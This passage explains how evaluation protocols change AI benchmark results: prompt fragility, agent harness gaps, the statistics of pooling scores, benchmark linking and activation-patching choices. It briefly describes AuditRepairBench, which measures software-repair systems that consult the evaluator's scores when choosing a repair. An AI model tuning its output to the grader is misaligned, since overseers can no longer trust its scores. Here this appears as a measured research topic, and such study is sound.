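Parupudi calls a question stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. On average, 85% of the questions a model got right in the reference configuration were unstable. Parupudi then compared the eleven pairs of neighbouring models in the reference ranking, ten of which had a gap in score. Unstable questions accounted for 95.7% of the gap on average. On the questions that were stable for both models, five pairs had identical results and four differed on one question.

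Requiring a correct answer in all 26 configurations is a very strict standard. If a model had a 97% chance of getting a question right in each configuration, independently, its chance of being right in all 26 would be about 45%. At 99% the chance would be 77%, and at 90% it would be 6%. Real results are not independent, because the same model is answering the same question each time, and this makes it more likely to be right in all 26. But a single unsuitable configuration can make most of the answers unstable at once. Because gemma4-31b scored 30.6% in its worst configuration, at least 65% of its correct reference answers had to count as unstable, however well it did in the other 25, and Parupudi reports that 96% did.

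The tie between neighbouring models is even less surprising. A stable question separates two models only if one gets it right all 26 times and the other gets it wrong all 26 times. A model that guesses afresh among four options each time has about one chance in 1,800 of always being wrong. Unless the weaker model consistently picks the same wrong answer, a question that only its neighbour can answer will usually be unstable. The stable questions were therefore unlikely to reveal a difference between neighbours even where one existed. Parupudi acknowledges part of this, noting that a narrower grid would leave more stable questions and might separate some of the pairs.

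Two pairs of models show that a gap can be reliable even when, by Parupudi's measure, unstable questions account for all of it. In the reference configuration, mixtral-8x7b leads llama3.2-3b by 8.2 points, and it stays ahead in all 26 configurations. The 5.2-point lead of qwen3-32b over qwen3-4b reverses in only one configuration.

The models gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b are 0.1 points apart in the reference configuration, but the one that scores lower there is ahead in 21 of the 26 configurations. For llama3.1-8b and mixtral-8x7b, which are 1.3 points apart, the order reverses in 19. Across all 66 pairs of models, a typical configuration reverses the order of about 29%. A lead of about a point on a single protocol is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, though some of the larger leads hold in nearly every configuration.

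Parupudi also warns about shortened benchmarks, which keep the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. The 100 questions that did this best were unstable for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for all questions. The correlation between how well a question separated models and how unstable it was was modest, at 0.28, and twelve models is a small sample for judging which questions separate models well. Still, a question near the limit of many models' ability would plausibly both separate them and be sensitive to small prompt changes.

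### Published gaps between agent harnesses

The harness has more influence when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools, because it controls what the model can see and do at every step. Zhang and colleagues gathered published cases in which the model stayed the same and the harness changed. Most concern versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix real bugs in open-source software. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

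| Benchmark | Model | Change of harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL, a standard harness, to Claude Code, Anthropic's own product | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent, an academic harness, to the harness of its maker, xAI | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent to a general-purpose harness | 68% to 34% |
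| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium effort | SWE-agent to a general-purpose harness | 46% to 12% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Before and after an automated search for a better harness | 69.7% to 77.0% |

In the first row, moving Claude Opus 4.5 from the standard harness to Claude Code raised its SWE-bench Pro score by 9.5 points. That is about twice the spread among the six leading models on the standard harness, whose scores ranged from 41.0% to 45.9%, a difference of 4.9 points.

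These examples can't show how large a typical difference is. Zhang and colleagues chose them to support an argument that the harness often matters more than the model, and some of the figures come from companies describing their own products. The 34-point drops are between a harness built for software repair and one that wasn't, so they measure the effect of a poor fit. Zhang and colleagues also point out that teams with different budgets built these harnesses, which makes it hard to tell which feature caused a gain.

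### A controlled experiment with three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran every combination of three models and three harnesses twice on each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All 1,800 attempts used the same task order, 50-step limit and tests of the finished repair.

The minimal harness gave the model its whole history and every available tool and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarized older steps, retrieved relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried temporary failures up to three times. The full harness added a check after each step, a detector for repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

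| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 |

Switching from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13.0 points and each of the other models' scores by 8.5. Within any one harness, the models' scores differed by at most 5.0 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models.

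The logs contain a possible explanation for the differences in score. With the minimal harness, a model often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something that had worked. The improved harness narrowed the range of what the model did, and the checks in the full harness caught repairs that fixed one test but broke others.

However, the ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because a public leaderboard placed them within a point of each other, and they built the minimal harness as a deliberately bare baseline. Both decisions push the ratio up. Someone choosing between two well-made harnesses would care more about the step from the improved harness to the full one, which raised GLM-5.1's score by 9.0 points, GPT-5.4's by 5.0 and Kimi K2.6's by only 1.5.

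The experiment also found that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but some of these reversals depend on very small differences. Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by half a point with the improved harness, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. If GPT-5.4 had solved two more tasks, two of the six reversals would have disappeared. The rise of GLM-5.1 is better supported. It went from 2.0 points behind GPT-5.4 with the improved harness to 2.0 points ahead with the full one, and the direction of the change was the same in both runs. The two runs of each combination of model and harness never differed by more than a point, but this doesn't show how the scores would change with another 100 tasks. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the scores.

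### Seven ready-made harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested harnesses that people already use, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode, each with its own prompts, tools and memory. It ran seven harnesses with ten models on 274 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents. Programs checked the finished files against several requirements per task, giving partial credit when only some were met and a score of zero for a safety violation.

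For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with the OpenCode harness and 25.9 with Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

The Qwen result shows a clear mismatch between the model and Goose, which has no tool for reading text files and expects the model to use the command line. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't offer, 68 of which were attempts to read a file. Other models switched to the command line. Qwen's calls to missing tools occurred in only 33 of the 261 inspected tasks, so they can't account for the whole gap. In other runs, Qwen worked out the main decisions but never turned them into files.

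Among the eight models that Yao and colleagues accessed through commercial services, the choice of harness affected scores about as much as the choice of model. The gap between the best and worst model ranged from 4.8 points in OpenCode to 11.6 in Claude Code, while the gap between the best and worst harness for each model ranged from 5.0 to 9.5. The ratio was very different in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the models were more closely matched and one harness was deliberately bare.

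Even these gaps are partly due to one weak harness, Nanobot, which had the lowest score with GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without it, these models' gaps shrink from 5.0–8.5 points to 2.6–4.1 points.

Chance accounts for some of the remaining differences in score. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness once, at a temperature that allows random variation. When they chose a harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested it on the others, the average score stayed within 0.14 points of the average with one harness for all models. So although six of the seven harnesses had the best average score with at least one model, these small preferences give little practical guidance.

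The result was different when only fully completed tasks counted. Choosing a harness for each model then raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The scoring rule could also greatly change the gap between two harnesses. With GLM-5.3, OpenCode's average score was 70.3 and Codex's was 68.6, a difference of 1.7 points. But the model completed every requirement in 35.8% of tasks with OpenCode and 22.3% with Codex, a difference of 13.5 points. With 274 tasks, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about four points. The true gap may be smaller than 13.5 points, because this was among the largest of many comparisons, but it is unlikely to be zero.

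Models with higher average scores also tended to vary less from harness to harness, which is somewhat reassuring for people who compare only the strongest systems. But the full-credit rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, still varied by 9.1 points.

Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the models on 26 tasks involving images and other media, where the gaps were often larger. Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 with Codex and 72.7 with the OpenClaw harness. The exact figures deserve less weight than those for the 274 general tasks, because there were so few tasks and only one run of each.

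### Keeping the figures apart

Score changes this large are manageable when the evaluator labels them, as ARC Prize did in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. METR, a research organization, had to distinguish between its own figures when its set of tasks changed. It measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised set of tasks and put it at 3 hours 34 minutes. GPT-5 had not improved in between, so a chart comparing its old figure with a newer model's figure on the revised tasks would have overstated the newer model's progress. Readers can avoid this error by checking the version number. A correction in March 2026 then lowered the values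 for recent models by up to 20%, so anyone quoting a horizon from that year needs its date as well as its version.

### A ranking that held

Some protocol changes make little difference. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 software repair systems in *AuditRepairBench*. Some of these systems look at the evaluator's output, such as its scores or written reasons, when choosing which repair to submit. The benchmark ranks systems by how often their choice changes when that output is hidden.

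Producing the ranking involves choosing how certain to be before labelling a case, how much weight to give each group of tasks, and what to do with undecided cases. Hu and colleagues tried eleven alternatives they considered sensible. The same system came first every time, and at least nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. The rank correlation with the main ranking, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.92 and 0.98.

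All eleven alternatives analysed the same completed runs, so this tested one layer of the protocol. Changing the evaluator had a larger effect. When Hu and colleagues replaced a public benchmark's usual pass-rate evaluator with one that combined test cases differently, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.74, and changes in the top three affected seven of the sixty systems. Four of those seven used the evaluator's output to choose their repairs, and hiding that output from them reduced their movement in the ranking by 3.2 to 4.5 places.

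The stability also depends on which alternatives count as sensible. The main version labels a case positive if its score is at least 0.90 and negative if it is at most 0.10. Lowering the negative threshold to 0.05 barely changed the ranking. Also raising the positive threshold to 0.95 put a different system first and reduced the correlation to 0.79. Hu and colleagues call that pair of thresholds over-restrictive and leave it out of the eleven. Someone who considers 0.95 an ordinary threshold would conclude that the winner depends on the analysis.

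## Why should results from different protocols not be pooled, and when can they be combined?

An average of results from different protocols depends on how many results came from each protocol, as well as on the models. It can rank two models in the wrong order or give a narrow margin of error for a score that no protocol produced. Researchers can combine results if the protocols match, if every model ran under every protocol, if tests have shown that two protocols give nearly the same scores, or if shared models or questions let them convert one protocol's scores to the other's scale.

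### The parts of a score

Statisticians often write a score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + protocol effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is the difference between a model's average result across all protocols and the overall average. The protocol effect is the difference between a protocol's average result across all models and the overall average. The interaction is what is left of a model-protocol pair's average result after subtracting the overall average and both effects. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

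The experiment in which Zhang and colleagues ran three models with three harnesses provides real numbers for most of these terms. The overall average of their nine scores is 58.1, and the full harness averages 5.1 points above it. GLM-5.1's own average is within 0.1 points of the overall one. Without an interaction, GLM-5.1 would therefore have scored about 63.2 with the full harness. It scored 65.5, so the interaction is 2.3 points. The same arithmetic gives the other values:

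| | Model effect | Interaction, minimal harness | Interaction, improved harness | Interaction, full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Harness effect | | −4.9 | −0.1 | +5.1 |

Of the variance in the nine scores, 88% comes from the harness, 9% from the interaction between harness and model, and 3% from the model. The published ratio of harness variance to model variance, 7.8, counts the interaction as model variance, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance between models within each harness and then averaged. The interaction makes up about three quarters of that model variance, so most of the difference between these closely matched models on any one harness was specific to that harness.

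Separating interaction from noise requires repeated runs, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers, uses three runs of each combination of system, question and judge. Zhang and colleagues ran each pairing twice, and the two runs agreed closely, so little of the interaction in their experiment is run-to-run noise.

Variances add up this way only under certain assumptions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) assumes that the random effects are independent and average zero, and that no interaction involves more than two factors. It also assumes that different wordings of a prompt are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could replace any other without changing the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning or the scoring. By that standard, the letter and digit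 prompts in Parupudi's fragility grid are not exchangeable, because they change the answer format.

### A reversal by composition

Suppose that two models, A and B, have five results each from protocols P and Q, with different numbers of results from each protocol.

| Model | Score under P | Score under Q | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (four results) | 80 (one result) | 64 |
| B | 55 (one result) | 75 (four results) | 71 |

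Model A beats model B by five points under both protocols, P and Q, but B leads by seven points in the pooled means. Both models score 20 points higher under Q than under P. Because Q supplied one fifth of A's results and four fifths of B's, it adds 4 points to A's mean and 16 to B's. This 12-point difference outweighs A's real lead of five points.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Collecting more results in the same proportions would leave the means at 64 and 71 and make the wrong answer look more certain. The imbalance can easily arise, for instance when one company publishes mostly results from its own harness and independent evaluators test its competitor with a plainer one. Pooled statistics also reversed in a study of circuits, the groups of internal components said to produce a model's behaviour.

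In this example, comparing A with B under each protocol gives a five-point lead both times, and subtracting 20 points from every Q score would give the same answer. Both remedies work because there is no interaction, meaning that switching protocols changes A's and B's scores by the same amount.

### When the protocols disagree on the winner

Now suppose that A scores 75 and B scores 80 under Q, while their P scores stay at 60 and 55. Moving from P to Q adds 15 points to A's score and 25 to B's. Subtracting a constant from both Q scores can't remove the disagreement, because B still leads by five under Q and trails by five under P. If an analyst subtracts A's 15-point gain from B's Q score, the result is 65, which is 10 points more than B scored under P.

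A separate correction for each model would work, but calculating it requires running both models under both protocols, which gives the analyst all four scores and makes conversion unnecessary.

With equal weights, both models average 67.5, though neither protocol produced a tie. If Q gets a share w of the weight, A's lead is 5 − 10w, so A wins when w is below one half and B wins when it is above. The winner therefore depends on the weights, which can't be derived statistically. A buyer whose own use resembles Q should choose B.

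### A precise average of two different things

Suppose a model gets 60% of 1,000 questions right under one protocol and 80% of another 1,000 under a second. The usual way to pool such results is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so that more precise results count for more. The standard errors are 1.55 and 1.26 points, so the 60% result gets two fifths of the weight and the 80% result gets three fifths. The pooled score is 72%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.9 points.

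The resulting interval, from 70.1% to 73.9%, contains neither score. It would be a good estimate if both protocols measured the same underlying percentage and the scores differed only because of which questions happened to be sampled. The 80% result also gets more weight only because sampling error shrinks as a percentage approaches 100, which is unrelated to the quality of the protocol.

Cochran's Q (unrelated to the protocol called Q above) is a standard statistic from meta-analysis, the combining of results from separate studies, and can be used to detect the problem. Each result's distance from the pooled score is divided by that result's standard error and squared, and Q is the sum of these squares. Here the distances are 12 and 8 points, which contribute 60 and 40, so Q = 100. If two results differed only by chance, Q would average 1 and would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

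I-squared is the percentage of Q that exceeds the value expected by chance, which is the number of results minus one. Here it is (100 − 1)/100, or 99%, so sampling error accounts for almost none of the variation between the results.

I-squared rises with the number of questions even when the gap between the scores stays the same, so a reader also needs the gap to know how large the disagreement is. With only 100 questions per protocol, the same scores of 60% and 80% would give Q = 10 and an I-squared of 90%. With 10,000 questions per protocol, I-squared would be 99.9%. The calculation also assumes that the two protocols used separate questions. If they used the same ones, the analyst should compare the answers question by question.

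### What a random-effects average estimates

Researchers often respond to high heterogeneity by computing a random-effects average. This method assumes that each protocol has its own true score and that the protocols are a random sample from a larger population, and it estimates the average score over that population. For scores of 60% and 80%, the standard formula gives a between-protocol standard deviation of about 14 points and an average of 70%, with a margin of 19.6 points.

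An interval from 50% to 90% reflects the uncertainty better than one from 70.1% to 73.9%, but it is still too narrow because it treats the 14-point spread as known, when it was estimated from only two protocols. Using the t distribution to account for this widens the margin to about 127 points, more than the entire 100-point scale, so two protocols provide almost no information about a population of protocols.

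Even an average over many protocols would not estimate the model's score under any one of them. A prediction interval for the score under a new protocol must be wider than the interval for the average, because it includes the spread between protocols as well as the uncertainty about the average.

The average also has a clear meaning only if the population of protocols is clearly defined. Nobody has a list of all reasonable protocols to draw from at random, and researchers choose the ones they know, have the resources to run, or consider suitable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the variance between harnesses depends on which harnesses are included and how often each occurs, and that no standard exists for deciding either.

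*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from the "broader universe of commonly used strategies". The families are a base prompt, one that elicits step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates the use of retrieved documents. These are sensible choices, but agreement among three hand-picked families is weak evidence about a fourth that works differently.

A small sample can be uninformative even if we assume it is random. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats four harnesses and four benchmarks as random draws to estimate whether a model's relative safety would hold under a different harness or benchmark. Its reliability measure runs from 0, where the ranking would not carry over at all, to 1. Three versions of the analysis gave 0.58, 0.00 and 0.37. Each uncertainty interval ran from 0 to at least 0.75, so the ranking could carry over well or not at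 all.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* separates random error from the effects of fixed choices. Averaging shrinks random error, such as that from the choice of questions, small variations in wording and repeated runs. It does not shrink the effect of a fixed choice, such as the temperature or the scoring method, unless the researcher averages over different choices. The paper recommends reporting the effect of such choices beside the main result. For the example above, that means publishing both 60% and 80%, each with the name of its protocol.

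### Matching, crossing and testing for equivalence

The simplest results to combine are those with matching fingerprints. If the record covers everything that affects the score, the results are repeats of one measurement, and their average has less run-to-run noise than any single run. Averaging does not reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions, so ten runs on the same 1,000 questions are not equivalent to one run on 10,000 questions.

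When protocols differ, running every model under every protocol (a crossed design) prevents the pooled ranking of two models from reversing just because their results come from different mixes of protocols. The analyst calculates the difference between two models under each protocol and averages those differences only if they are similar. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models and two harnesses, with the task order, computing environment, scoring program and stopping rules held constant.

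Researchers may also pool results from two protocols after showing that the difference between them is too small to matter. They first choose a margin, such as two points, and then check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Failing to find a difference is not enough. With 1,000 separate questions per protocol and scores near 70%, the interval extends 3.4 points either way, so even identical scores could not establish equivalence within two points. If both protocols use the same 1,000 questions and their verdicts differ on only 5% of them, the interval extends about 1.2 points either way. Equivalence shown for some models may not hold for others.

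### Rescoring published results

Papers that introduce a model often copy competitors' published scores into a table beside their own. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) instead tested four competitors under their own protocol and compared the scores with those the developers had published. The dQwen3.5 models and these competitors are diffusion language models, which fill in the masked positions of a text in a flexible order, whereas most language models write from left to right.

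Across 18 comparisons, the median difference between published and new scores was about two points. Scores differed by at most 2.3 points in the six comparisons on knowledge and mathematics tests, but by more than 13 in two comparisons on programming tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, Dream-7B's published score was 57.9 and its new score was 44.5. For the published score, its developers had used random sampling to generate the code and a separate program to clean it up before testing.

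Dream-Coder-7B's published score on MBPP, another set of Python problems, was 75.9, but it got 62.4 when Xue and colleagues rescored it. Its developers had used a version of MBPP with 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used one with 500. Both the settings and the test changed, so we can't tell from the difference in scores how much the settings mattered.

A median difference of two points is enough to change the rankings. The largest dQwen3.5 model, in the version with less training, had the best score among diffusion models of its size on four of seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it beat Dream-7B by 74.98 to 74.91, a difference of one question in 1,319, but Dream-7B's published score was 77.2. On HumanEval+, which adds harder checks, it beat Dream-Coder-7B, whose published score was 60.4, by 59.2 to 57.9. Two of the four first places would have gone to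 competitors if Xue and colleagues had copied the published scores.

Using the same protocol for every model made the comparison consistent, though not necessarily neutral. The competing models scored below their published results in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Xue and colleagues replaced the developers' recommended ways of generating text with a single method, so their table shows which model does best with that method.

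Xue and colleagues also ran a small crossed test, changing only the markers around the code in the MBPP prompts. Across 14 model versions, the change in score ranged from −1.4 to +6.2 points and averaged 1.8, so correcting every score by this average would leave errors of up to 4.4 points. One of their main comparisons reversed, although they call the relative picture broadly unchanged. With the standard markers, dQwen3.5-2B led a model of similar size and more conventional design by 34.2 to 30.4. With the alternative markers, it trailed by 34.4 to 35.4. That one-point gap is five problems out of 500, which is nearly a tie, but it removes most of the support for dQwen3.5-2B's lead.

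### Scoring the same examples

Comparing protocols can also go wrong if each is scored on different examples. Monahan and da Silva ran into this problem in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), which studied forecasts of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. They compared three forecasting methods at 425 European monitoring stations: persistence (which assumes that pollution will stay as it is), SARIMA (a classical statistical model), and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees).

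They ranked the methods under two protocols. A static split fits each method once, on older data, while rolling-origin evaluation refits it every month. Both score forecasts for the same dates, one to seven days ahead.

Monahan and da Silva measured how far the rankings moved by subtracting the rank correlation between the two orders from 1 and averaging the result over the seven forecast distances. The measure ranges from 0 for identical orders to 2 for complete reversals. With three methods, swapping one neighbouring pair at every distance gives 0.67. Changing the protocol gave an average of 0.801, and at 35.3% of stations it changed which method came first for most of the seven distances.

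That figure needs a comparison, because rankings may also move when an analyst changes a minor detail within one protocol. Monahan and da Silva therefore shifted the monthly refitting dates by fifteen days. In an early version of this test, the shift also changed which forecasts were scored, and the rankings moved by 0.721. That result suggested that changing the whole protocol affected the rankings only slightly more than shifting the dates did.

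Repeating the test with identical scored forecasts reduced the movement to 0.230. The earlier figure had mixed the effect of the refitting dates with the effect of scoring different days. A version with nine forecasting methods had the same problem. The winner changed at 85.9% of stations when only 0.5% of the scored forecasts matched, and at 22.8% when all of them matched.

The static split's worse results owe little to the age of its training data. At a typical European station, those data ended 637 days before the test period, but extending them up to the test period changed the movement between protocols only from 0.801 to 0.773.

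Averaging within a protocol didn't remove the disagreement between protocols either. When Monahan and da Silva combined the rankings from 13 versions of the static split, the winner still differed from that of a single rolling-origin run at 33.2% of stations. When they combined 15 rolling-origin versions and compared them with a single static split, the winners differed at 36.7%. Extra runs can remove noise from the choice of dates, but not the effect of the protocol. The study covers one pollutant and fairly simple methods, so its figures don't show how large the effect would be for language models.

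### Linking through shared questions or models

Examination boards have long had to compare people who took different tests, since reusing last year's questions would let candidates learn the answers. They use test equating, which adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between versions of a test. The versions must share either some questions or some test-takers.

Suppose two classes each average 70% on different versions of an exam. The versions share twenty questions, on which the first class averages 60% and the second 66%. The second class seems to be stronger but got the same total, so its version was probably harder. The simplest adjustment would add six points to the second class's scores. Specialists use "equating" only for versions built to the same design, whose adjusted scores are interchangeable, and "linking" for looser conversions between tests.

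Models can serve as the shared candidates. If several models have been run under both P and Q, an analyst can estimate the conversion between the protocols and apply it to a model that has been run only under Q. The conversion has to be about the same for every model, a condition that testing specialists call population invariance. This means that the interaction in the sum above has to be small.

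An analyst can check this by leaving out one model and predicting its score. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each gained 8.5 points from the minimal harness to the full one. Adding 8.5 to GLM-5.1's minimal score predicts 61.0 with the full harness, which would put it second, but it scored 65.5 and came first. The 4.5-point error is nearly as large as the 5.0-point range among the three models with the full harness, so the conversion is too crude to rank them.

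In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied linking on a large scale. Most of them work at Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, and Google DeepMind funded the work. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Many models have no benchmark in common, because older models fail the newest benchmarks and newer models get almost everything right on the old ones.

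They assume that a score follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. Models that took both an easy benchmark and a hard one determine how far apart the two are, which connects models that never took the same test.

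The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

The method needs enough overlap, so Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. It also assumes that one number describes a model's capability, which they say is not strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. These prediction errors are interactions between model and benchmark. The formula still fits fairly well, with an average R-squared of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than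 25 scores, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

This method accounts for differences in protocol less fully than for differences between benchmarks. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself with consistent settings, but results from outside sources generally come from different harnesses, and the formula has no term for the harness. Where one model had several scores from different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often. If five settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about 3.5 points too high on average.

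One improvement would be to treat each combination of benchmark and protocol as a separate test with its own difficulty and slope. ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter would be two tests, linked by the models evaluated on both. This would account for a harness that helps every model, but interactions between model and harness would still cause errors.

### Does refusing to pool waste evidence?

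Zhang and colleagues argue that when benchmarks have undisclosed harnesses, the effects of those harnesses need not average to zero as results accumulate. Still, setting results aside because their protocols differ can seem wasteful, especially when a single run of an agent benchmark is expensive. Meta-analysis can combine many small studies to settle a question that none of them could settle alone.

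Results can be reported together without being pooled. Monahan and da Silva repeated their European study at 365 monitoring stations in the United States and reported the two sets of results side by side. In Europe, changing the protocol moved the rankings by 0.801 and changed the winner at 35.3% of stations. In the United States, the figures were 0.772 and 31.5%. Reporting them separately shows that the effect recurred in an independent network, which a single average over all 790 stations would have hidden.

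Statistical models can also use all the results without treating the protocols as identical. For example, a hierarchical model estimates a separate difference between A and B under each protocol, then pulls poorly measured differences towards the average of the rest by an amount that depends on how much the protocols appear to disagree. With only two or three protocols, however, that disagreement is hard to estimate from the data, so the answer depends largely on the analyst's assumptions.

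Results from different protocols can also be combined into a single number when there is a reason for the weights. A company that expects to do 70% of its work under conditions like Q can weight Q at 70%, and the weighted average estimates the performance it will get. In a pooled leaderboard, the weights depend on which results people happened to publish.

A crossed design multiplies the number of runs, and strict pooling rules can exclude useful data. Monahan and da Silva left out a second European collection with 1,172 eligible stations because its data had not gone through the same verification. They avoided mixing data of different quality but gave up a large sample that they could have analysed separately.

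Whether scores from different protocols can be pooled depends on the size of the difference being measured. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale corresponds to as much as 26 percentage points, far more than the usual gap between harnesses. The ten most capable models in their data are within about 0.2 units of each other, or at most five points on such a benchmark. An ordinary change of harness can move a score by that much. Pooled scores can therefore show that models improved greatly over several years, but they can't reliably rank the top models.

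## Which protocol choices change what a circuit study finds?

The components a circuit study identifies, and how well the finished circuit seems to work, can depend on the corrupted prompt, the replacement value, the output measure and the size of the parts that researchers switch off. For one well-known circuit, researchers found six of the thirteen known components with each of two ways of corrupting the prompt, but the two sets differed. Sharing a protocol doesn't guarantee agreement, since two teams that trained the same kind of small network on the same task published conflicting accounts of how it works.

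### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The model outputs a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. The circuit for a behaviour consists of some of these components and the connections between them.

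Researchers often look for circuits by activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, where the answer is "Paris", and save the activations, the numbers that each component produces.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, where the answer is "Rome", and record the output.
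3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved in step 1.

If the output in step 3 moves towards "Paris", the component matters for telling the two landmarks apart. A common measure of the movement is the logit difference, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), scaled by the gap between the two ordinary runs:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

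Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run. Patching this component restores 2 of the 8 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so the effect is 0.25.

The researchers repeat this for every component and keep those with large effects. Zhang and Nanda count an attention head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average. To test a finished circuit, researchers usually run the clean prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and calculate its faithfulness:

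faithfulness = 100% × LD with only the circuit intact / LD of the full model

A score of 100% means the circuit matches the full model. A higher score means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it favors the wrong answer.

Each step leaves something to decide:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Corrupted input | Swap a key word for a similar one, or add random noise to its numerical encoding |
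| Replacement value | Zero, an average over many prompts, or the activation from another prompt |
| Direction | Copy clean activations into the corrupted run, or corrupted ones into the clean run |
| Output measure | Probability of the right answer, logit difference, or the change in the whole output distribution |
| Component size | Layers, heads, neurons, or single connections between components |
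| Threshold | How large an effect earns a component its place |
| Prompt set | Which sentences, how many, and which positions in them |

### Noise or another landmark?

In an influential 2022 study, Meng and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. They corrupted their prompts by adding random numbers (Gaussian noise) to the encoding of the subject. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one.

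The patching effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with replacement. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers were patched together. Someone who had started with replacement would have had much less reason to single out those layers. On some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, however, replacement gave the more concentrated result.

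The corruption method also changed which attention heads Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small's well-studied circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already published a circuit for this task, so Zhang and Nanda could check their detections against it. These are their results over 500 prompts, with probability as the measure.

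| Kind of head | In the published circuit | Found with replacement | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, which copy a name to the output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token heads, which signal a repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
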